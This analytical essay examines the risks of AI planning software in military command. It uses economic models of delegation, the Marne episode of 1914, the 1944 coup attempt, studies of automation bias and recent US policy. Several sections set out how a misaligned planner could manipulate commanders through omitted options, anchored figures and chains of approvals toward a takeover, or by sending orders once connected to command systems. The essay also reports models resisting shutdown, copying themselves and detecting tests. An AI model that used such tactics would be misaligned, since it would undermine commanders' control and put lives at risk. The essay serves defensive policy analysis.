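Aghion and Tirole examine a related problem, in which the adviser has information that would make it easier for the commander to investigate. Sharing it helps the adviser only if the adviser expects the commander's own choice to give it more than a fraction e of its possible benefit, where e is the adviser's chance of finding its own favourite option. More capable advisers therefore have less reason to help a commander check them. An adviser who finds its favourite 95% of the time would keep the information back unless the two sides' interests were almost identical.

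The model also assumes that an unsuitable choice is no worse than doing nothing, but a bad war plan can be much worse. If a good choice gains 1 and a bad one loses 9, a commander who knows nothing about the options should approve the adviser's choice only if α is above 0.9. A sensible commander would therefore approve a change of supply route without much thought, but not an attack that could lose the division. Aghion and Tirole note that commanders who can verify what the adviser reports can protect themselves further by refusing to approve anything until the adviser has provided the evidence that rules out the disastrous option.

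Both protections work only if the commander can safely wait, and in a battle, waiting may be as dangerous as a bad decision. Finally, the model assumes that people carry out whatever the commander chooses. Two episodes from German military history show what can happen when a commander is out of touch and when the people receiving orders begin to doubt them.

### Hentsch on the Marne, 1914

In early September 1914, French and British forces counterattacked the German armies advancing through northern France. As the German First Army turned to meet an attack from the direction of Paris, a gap of about 30 miles opened between it and the Second Army. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, was in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from the First Army, and wireless messages took eight hours or more to arrive. On 8 September, he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, the head of an intelligence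 section, on a 400-mile round trip by car to find out what was happening to five of his armies.

Hentsch spent that night at the headquarters of the Second Army, whose commander, Karl von Bülow, decided early the next morning to withdraw behind the river Marne. Hentsch agreed and drove on to the First Army. Its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, objected to retreating because the army was in the middle of an attack and its troops were exhausted and mixed up. Hentsch replied that he had full powers, and drew the lines for the retreat on Kuhl's map. He never saw the army's commander, Alexander von Kluck. The First Army retreated, and Germany lost its chance of a quick victory in the west.

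People have argued about Hentsch's powers ever since. He asked for an inquiry, which reported in 1917. *The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 2024), a reprint of a British general's 1922 article, gives its findings in full. The inquiry cleared Hentsch. It found that Moltke had authorised him to issue binding instructions if a retreat had already begun on the right wing, and that Bülow's decision met that condition. Hentsch claimed wider powers, saying Moltke had told him to order the whole army back if necessary. Gerhard Tappen, the head of the operations section, remembered that the importance of holding on was stressed in a discussion before Hentsch left.

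Moltke gave his instructions orally, so nobody can settle the matter from them. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, an essay named after the German practice of giving subordinates a task and letting them choose the method, says it is still unclear whether the instructions allowed Hentsch to order a retreat. HistoryNet puts Hentsch's "recommendation" in quotation marks and asks whether the two armies could have held their ground if their commanders had refused to follow it.

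In the model's terms, Moltke's E was close to zero. By 8 September, he had no clear idea how the battle was going, and a staff officer on the spot couldn't wait half a day for his answer. When Hentsch returned, Moltke's headquarters let the retreat continue.

But Hentsch was more than an adviser. He spoke in the name of the Supreme Command, and since the war of 1870–71 the German army had expected such officers to explain orders and, if necessary, give them. He had done something similar a few days earlier, when he brought the First Army an order to turn and face Paris and then told its staff that there was no need to hurry. The army kept moving south. Kuhl had served on the general staff for 22 years and knew both Hentsch and this custom.

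It is also uncertain how much difference Hentsch made on 9 September. The Second Army was retreating anyway, which would have left the First Army exposed. By Hentsch's account, Kuhl had already accepted this when the two met. The First Army's war diary describes Kuhl as objecting, but the army's staff wrote that entry the next day. The episode is good evidence that a fairly junior officer can decide what an army does when his superiors are out of touch, but weaker evidence that an adviser could do the same without being authorised to speak for them.

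Hentsch's influence also damaged his reputation. Rumours in Germany falsely claimed that he had been court-martialled and shot. An inquiry cleared him, but many people still blamed him afterwards. He died during surgery in February 1918.

### The orders of 20 July 1944

Thirty years later, a group of German officers issued orders they had no authority to give. Operation Valkyrie was an official plan for using the Replacement Army, which controlled troops inside Germany, to put down internal unrest. Peter Hoffmann's *The History of the German Resistance, 1933–1945* describes how Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, the chief of staff to that army's commander, and his fellow conspirators adapted the plan for a coup. On 20 July 1944, Stauffenberg set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters and flew back to Berlin. The conspirators then sent out the Valkyrie orders, announcing that Hitler was dead and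 that a group of party leaders was trying to seize power. The claim about party leaders disguised the coup as a response to one, so the orders appeared to fall within the plan's original purpose.

For a few hours, parts of the plan worked. A guard battalion sealed off the government quarter in Berlin, and troops in Paris arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and its security service. But Hitler had survived. Stauffenberg's own commander, General Friedrich Fromm, refused to take part, and Hitler's headquarters told the military districts to ignore the orders from Berlin. The commander of the guard battalion, Major Otto Ernst Remer, spoke to Hitler by phone and turned his troops against the conspirators. A firing squad shot Stauffenberg shortly after midnight, and the troops in Paris released their prisoners.

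The conspirators planned well enough to get troops onto the streets, but their orders lost authority when the recipients learned that someone with a stronger claim to their obedience had ordered the opposite. Hentsch faced no such contradiction, because nobody at Supreme Headquarters disowned what he had done in its name.

### Do people defer to machines?

The commander in Aghion and Tirole's model defers only when it makes sense to. Real people may trust a machine more than its record justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice when they should take it (algorithm aversion).

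A US Army War College wargame on 18 July 2025, held for officers on a course for theatre army staffs, produced an example of automation bias. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments, but the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

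Donovan's first recommendation looked reasonable but ignored resource limits. About 30 minutes later, the players realised that the plan wouldn't work. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change the plan. They attribute the delay to anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits what people consider afterwards. They describe their evidence as anecdotal. It comes from one team, and people can also become attached to a colleague's first idea.

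Results from larger experiments are more mixed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

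The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers are similar, a headquarters may be most likely to defer to AI soon after adopting it, when its staff know what the system can do but have seen few of its mistakes.

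In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. They analysed the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of these trials, including those in which the advice was correct, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

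Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, failing to follow correct advice in about 45% of the trials, although some participants may have been confident in their own answers. This is evidence against the idea that soldiers will do whatever a machine recommends. But the cadets were volunteers in an introductory course, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. An officer also can't check a campaign plan against a chart, as participants could with a wing shape.

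The cadets did respond to a good reputation, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Both findings fit the model, in which commanders check a better adviser less, and suggest that deference to AI planners will grow as they improve.

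The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the War College team asked for a plan before making its own. This may explain much of the difference between them. In the model's terms, the cadets already had information of their own when they saw the advice. A headquarters could do the same by having planners sketch a course of action before they open the software, which would take time but give them something to compare with its output.

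An organisation's rules matter too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot air defence system with the US Navy's AEGIS system. The Army's procedures favoured relying on the machine, while the Navy's favoured the crew's judgement. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot units killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. In their account, the failures began with an error in an automated aid and got worse because crews normally left the system on its automatic settings.

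The Navy's approach has also led to deaths. In 1988 the AEGIS system on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under great stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board. The CSET cases are evidence that training and procedures can make people defer more or less to automated systems, and that deferring less has its own dangers.

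Deference can also last for years. The CSET report describes how a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led the UK Post Office to prosecute 736 of its branch managers for theft and fraud. Despite a great deal of evidence to the contrary, officials continued to find it easier to believe that hundreds of people had turned to crime than that the software was wrong.

### What an adviser can change

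An adviser probably influences a commander most by choosing which options to present. In the relief example, a planner who wanted the move to fail could leave out the paved road and present only two poor options, the single road and the farm track. The commander would still choose freely between them, and every calculation in the briefing would be correct. A commander who knew the district might ask about the paved road, but one who had just arrived probably would not.

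An exercise at the War College on 1 July 2025 shows how easily people can miss an omission. Student strategists used Donovan to help prepare a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, but neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems can't reason about things outside their data. A simpler explanation is that nobody had mentioned Taiwan in the scenario or the prompts, and a newer system might well raise it. In either case, the students' willingness to disagree with what Donovan wrote didn't help them notice what it had left out.

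Advisers can also influence a decision through the figures they supply. If the first briefing puts the capacity of the second road at 40 vehicles an hour, later arguments will probably start from 40, even if nobody has measured the road. This kind of influence is hard to detect because a deliberately false figure has the same effect as an honest mistake.

Timing also gives an adviser some power. Aghion and Tirole point out that an adviser with an unsuitable proposal may want to submit it late, when the superior has less time to examine it, but that a superior who understands this will be suspicious of late proposals. AI planners produce drafts in seconds, so an unexplained delay would look odd. Pressure to decide quickly may be more common. Wilcox and Metcalf, in a podcast summarised by War Room (2026), warn against letting machines rush people into decisions.

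None of these methods requires command authority, and AI could apply them more widely than a human adviser could. Hentsch took two days to reach five armies by road. If five headquarters used the same AI system, it could leave out the same option at all five on the same morning.

### Where advice stops

An adviser has little influence over a commander who doesn't ask for advice. The air assault brigade at Fort Polk never asked its software for a course of action, so the brigade chose one without the software's recommendation. Commanders can also refuse a recommendation without giving a reason, and an adviser who keeps pressing the point will attract attention.

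Advice also has to appear to serve the mission. A relief headquarters might approve a poor route, but if the draft order sent 50 of the vehicles to occupy a television station, the commander, the operations officer and the drivers would all ask why. The conspirators of 1944 got round this problem for a few hours because an existing plan provided for seizing places like that. An adviser without such a plan can only recommend what the commander could plausibly have wanted. That advice could still do serious harm in a war, for example by prolonging it or moving forces away from where they are needed. It would seldom give the adviser lasting control of anything, because the forces would still answer to the same commanders afterwards.

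To get further by advice alone, a system would need approval for a series of choices, none of which looked wrong by itself. Suppose that a takeover took ten such steps, that the commander would reject any of them on understanding it, and that one rejection would expose the whole scheme. Unless the software could issue orders itself, its chance of getting all ten approved would be:

0.70^10 ≈ 3% if the commander understands 30% of decisions

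0.95^10 ≈ 60% if the commander understands 5%

The two commanders differ modestly on a single decision, which the busier one lets through 95% of the time and the other 70%. Over ten independent decisions, the busier one has about a 60% chance of letting everything through and the other about 3%, a 20-fold difference. Real decisions aren't independent, since a commander who becomes suspicious at one step will look harder at the next, so both of these chances are probably too high.

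Rival advice further reduces the planner's chance of getting all ten steps approved. Suppose the busier commander has a second adviser, who independently explains the problem in time in 60% of cases. The commander then remains uninformed in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of decisions, and the chance of getting all ten approvals falls from 60% to about one in 16,000. This drop depends on the second adviser being independent. If the second adviser is another copy of the same AI system, the chance could stay close to 60%.

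## What changes when planning software is connected to command systems?

Planning software that can only advise needs someone to approve each harmful step and other people to carry it out. Connecting it to command systems, the networks that carry reports and orders around an armed force, can remove the need for some of those people. How much a misaligned planner would gain depends on the kind of connection.

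### From recommendation to action

The most limited connection gives the software read access to operational data. In the relief example, it would receive the position and fuel level of every vehicle without waiting for a logistics officer to type them in. It couldn't move anything, but it would usually have information about a problem before the staff did. If the staff relied on its summaries, a misaligned planner could affect which problems they heard about and how soon. It would also have military intelligence that a system outside the headquarters would lack. Agent Network already has this kind of access.

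Drafting orders gives the software influence over details that a commander may never read. The commander might approve the paved road and a start time, but the order also sets departure times, fuel stops and the position of the repair crew. If the software chose these badly, it could delay the convoy without anyone deciding to. At Fort Polk, the air assault brigade's officers found reversed phase lines and non-existent control measures in AI output. Those were probably ordinary mistakes, but a staff would need to read just as carefully to catch deliberate errors.

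If the software also sends out approved orders, no staff officer has to handle the text after the commander approves it. A misaligned planner could then alter, delay or withhold orders to each unit. Units would also get used to receiving genuine orders from software, so an order that nobody had approved might look like any other. A digital signature would help if it covered the exact text and the software couldn't sign for the commander.

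When planning software can task uncrewed vehicles directly, there is no longer a person between the plan and the action. Drivers told to take 50 relief vehicles to a television station would ask why, and using uncrewed vehicles removes that check. A misaligned planner could therefore move vehicles by itself, limited by which ones it could task and how quickly someone stopped it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors have already built command applications that task drones automatically.

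US forces expect to have many more such vehicles. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon asked Congress to raise funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year, a 244-fold increase. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal year 2028. The command is still a proposal, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

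### Why planners may get more access

Planning systems currently have no authority to execute decisions, according to *Off Target*, a March 2026 working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. But the paper argues that a system that speeds up operational planning would need to be integrated with command systems to reach its full potential, and that pressure to relax such limits on authority is growing as AI improves.

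As planning software gets faster, people account for a larger share of the remaining delay. Suppose a road closes and the software produces a new convoy plan in eight seconds, but the staff needs an hour to check the plan, write the order and send it. Making the software ten times faster would save about seven seconds, while letting it write and send the order could save most of the hour.

CNAS therefore expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military use of AI. Armed forces already have long experience with unreliable systems. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let a Scud missile through, killing 28 American soldiers, and failures like this led to decades of investment in testing. The paper gives three reasons why a misaligned system is a different problem:

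- **Improving it can make things worse.** A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find more of them as it gets better.
- **It can pass its tests.** In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right anyway. Nothing in training had distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".
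- **Its errors are more likely to compound.** A misaligned system may keep working towards the wrong objective, and may resist correction.

A simple calculation shows why the last difference matters. Suppose that a plan links ten movements, and the software gets the timing of each wrong by 30 minutes. If each error is equally likely to be early or late, independently of the others, many of them cancel out, and the typical total is:

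30 minutes × √10 ≈ 95 minutes

If ten 30-minute errors all favour the same objective, they add up to 300 minutes. Staff who checked any single movement would find the same 30-minute error whether or not the errors all favoured that objective.

Tests may also be less reliable for models that can recognise them. On some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. CNAS accepts that many of the scenarios behind such findings are contrived, and that models have behaved worse in experiments than in actual use. But it suspects that misalignment may be more likely to appear in war, because war produces situations that nobody trained the model for and enemies try to create more of them.

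Researchers have also seen early signs of models overstepping the kind of limits a connected planner would have to respect. CNAS cites attempts by leading models to copy themselves to outside systems without authorisation and to resist shutdown. A planner that overstepped its limits might do little harm if it could only write text for a staff to read, but if it were permitted to send orders, it might send one that nobody had asked for. Developers' remedies for misalignment have not always kept pace as models have become more capable.

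### What US rules say about human decisions

In its press release announcing Agent Network, the Pentagon promised that the system "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". That promise covers one product, and the department is building many others. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that an intelligence security official outside the program expects governing all the department's agents to be nearly impossible.

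The main formal rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers to allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The 2023 version applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so software that plans a campaign or reroutes a supply convoy appears to fall outside it unless it is part of a weapon system. Even within that scope, there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

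President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026 in memorandum NSPM-11. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review every year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* reports that the memorandum also requires AI used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to AP, it directs the Pentagon to adopt systems that respect the chain of command. These requirements are broad enough to cover planning software, but they don't specify which decisions a person must make.

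Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks, including the risk that enemies could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause accidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran.

A revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes current systems as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It anticipates future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon, when asked about the revision, said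 a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The difference between approving and monitoring is largest when officers are overloaded. Suppose software produces 100 orders an hour and an officer has time to study 30. If each order needs approval and the officer approves only the ones they have studied, the other 70 wait. If the officer only monitors, all 100 go out, including the 70 that nobody has read.

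Congress has done less about the human role in planning. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. For 2027, the House passed a bill on 22 July that would create a program for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's version includes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Senate failed to open debate on its bill in July. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include such protections, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Kelly's provision concerns lethal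 force, so it might not cover an order moving fuel away from a brigade, even if the brigade lost a battle as a result.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who could limit the military's use of Claude. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and refused to let a supplier decide which operations were acceptable. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

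Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation "illegal and baseless" and ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

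Neither of Anthropic's restrictions prohibited staff planning, and Claude was part of Maven during the war with Iran. The dispute matters here because a supplier's terms are one of the few outside limits on what the military can connect a model to. If suppliers have to accept every lawful use, the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which are both more specific about weapons than about planning.

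The rulings also touch on whether a buyer can know what is inside a model. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin found Anthropic's technology no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That finding helped Anthropic's case, but it implies that changing suppliers would not remove the risk of hidden behaviour. CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's.

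### Smaller staffs

People could also lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over. *The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, argues that AI should let headquarters shrink. A smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. The article proposes making the deepest cuts among the people who produce information, keeping the experienced officers who can challenge that information, and testing the idea in one headquarters first.

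It also warns that officers may trust polished output that they did not produce and can't easily check, and that staff who stop planning unaided may be unable to do so when the network fails. As models improve, more persuasive reasoning could make a weak assumption harder to spot. An enemy could exploit this without tampering with the software, by setting out decoys and sending false signals for it to analyse.

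Both dangers grow if headquarters cut staff while the software produces more. A US division has 14 authorised posts in its plans and future operations cells. Suppose the people in them review 140 documents a day. In a ten-hour shift, each person has ten documents and an hour for each. If the division halves the staff and the software doubles its output, each person has 40 documents and 15 minutes for each. Every document still gets a human review, so checking compliance with a rule that requires one would not reveal the change.

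Planning skill can also disappear quickly. If planners serve in a cell for two years and the cell adopts software that does most of the planning, two years later nobody there will have done the job without it. They may have learned manual planning at a staff college, but only if the college still teaches it and makes them practise. Once the skill is gone, a commander who distrusts the software has no other plan to use.

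Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at a US national laboratory, describe a similar process across whole armed forces, applying the "gradual disempowerment" argument that Kulveit and colleagues made about society in general in 2025. Competing countries want faster and cheaper forces, so each decision to replace a person with AI looks sensible, and refusing may look irresponsible. As the systems take on more, their operations become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. Because each loss of control is small, people may not notice until they have given up their authority.

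This is a position paper, and it does not measure how much control any armed force has lost. According to the paper, researchers still need to define the process formally and find the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly compromised. Gradual loss of control is not a takeover in itself, since it can happen without any AI system trying to seize power. But it would leave fewer people in a position to stop a misaligned system.

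Lacey (2026) predicts in *Humanity's Last Order* that AI will run the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any country that insists on having people approve or even monitor its operations will lose. His prediction assumes AI that matches people at every cognitive task. He points out that Maven helped US forces plan and carry out over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. That is about one strike every four minutes, although many officers shared the work.

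Speed may well decide some battles, such as defending a ship against missiles. It is less obviously decisive in a campaign, where forces can take weeks to move and much of the planning time is spent reaching agreement. Lacey's account of superintelligent systems also assumes that they stay aligned. If they don't, a country that removed people from decisions to avoid defeat might lose control to its own software.

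### Forces that cannot refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that even dictators depend on other people to fight and govern, and that those people can refuse. It argues that robots and drones that replaced soldiers could instead be built to obey one person or a small group, who would then no longer have to win human supporters for a coup.

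The July 1944 plot failed partly because officers such as Remer turned against it. An uncrewed battalion would have had no officer to do that. If its software checked only whether an order came through the right channel, it would have kept obeying the conspirators until they lost control of that channel.

In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five American missiles approaching. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz cite this as a case where departing from procedure may have prevented a nuclear war. They ask whether military AI could allow this kind of disobedience, and whether anyone should build systems too dangerous to allow it.

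Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, rather than with AI takeover. But a misaligned planner that could task the forces would benefit from the loss of human refusal in the same way. Designers could partly replace that refusal by making automated forces reject unlawful orders, as Forethought recommends. The replacement would only be partial because some soldiers may refuse orders that others accept, while a thousand vehicles running the same software would probably all make the same choice. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and allow no single person to direct enough of it to stage a coup.

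### Would armed forces give up control?

A strong counterargument is that militaries have good reasons to be careful. Commanders remain responsible for what their forces do, and a weapon they can't control is most dangerous to the people near it. Armies also spend years testing equipment and guarding their chain of command. According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets but says that people must first be confident that it will direct violence only where they intend. Forethought accepts that militaries will be cautious with fully autonomous systems and test them carefully, but fears that competition could make them rush.

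A study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives this reply mixed support. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six principles for responsible AI that the department set out in 2021. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, so they may still add monitoring plans.

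An armed force also has much stronger reasons to insist on approving missile launches than new fuel stops for convoys. Automation will therefore probably reach routine logistics orders first, where staff time is scarce and mistakes seem minor, even though a fuel plan can determine where a brigade is able to fight.

Testing could cover this risk if testers assumed that the planning software was misaligned. CNAS recommends exercises in which a team of people plays a hostile model, gets the same access as the real one and tries to do harm without being caught. A headquarters could run the exercise first with read access, then with permission to draft orders and finally with permission to send them. It would give the software each new permission only after staff could reliably catch a team that had it.
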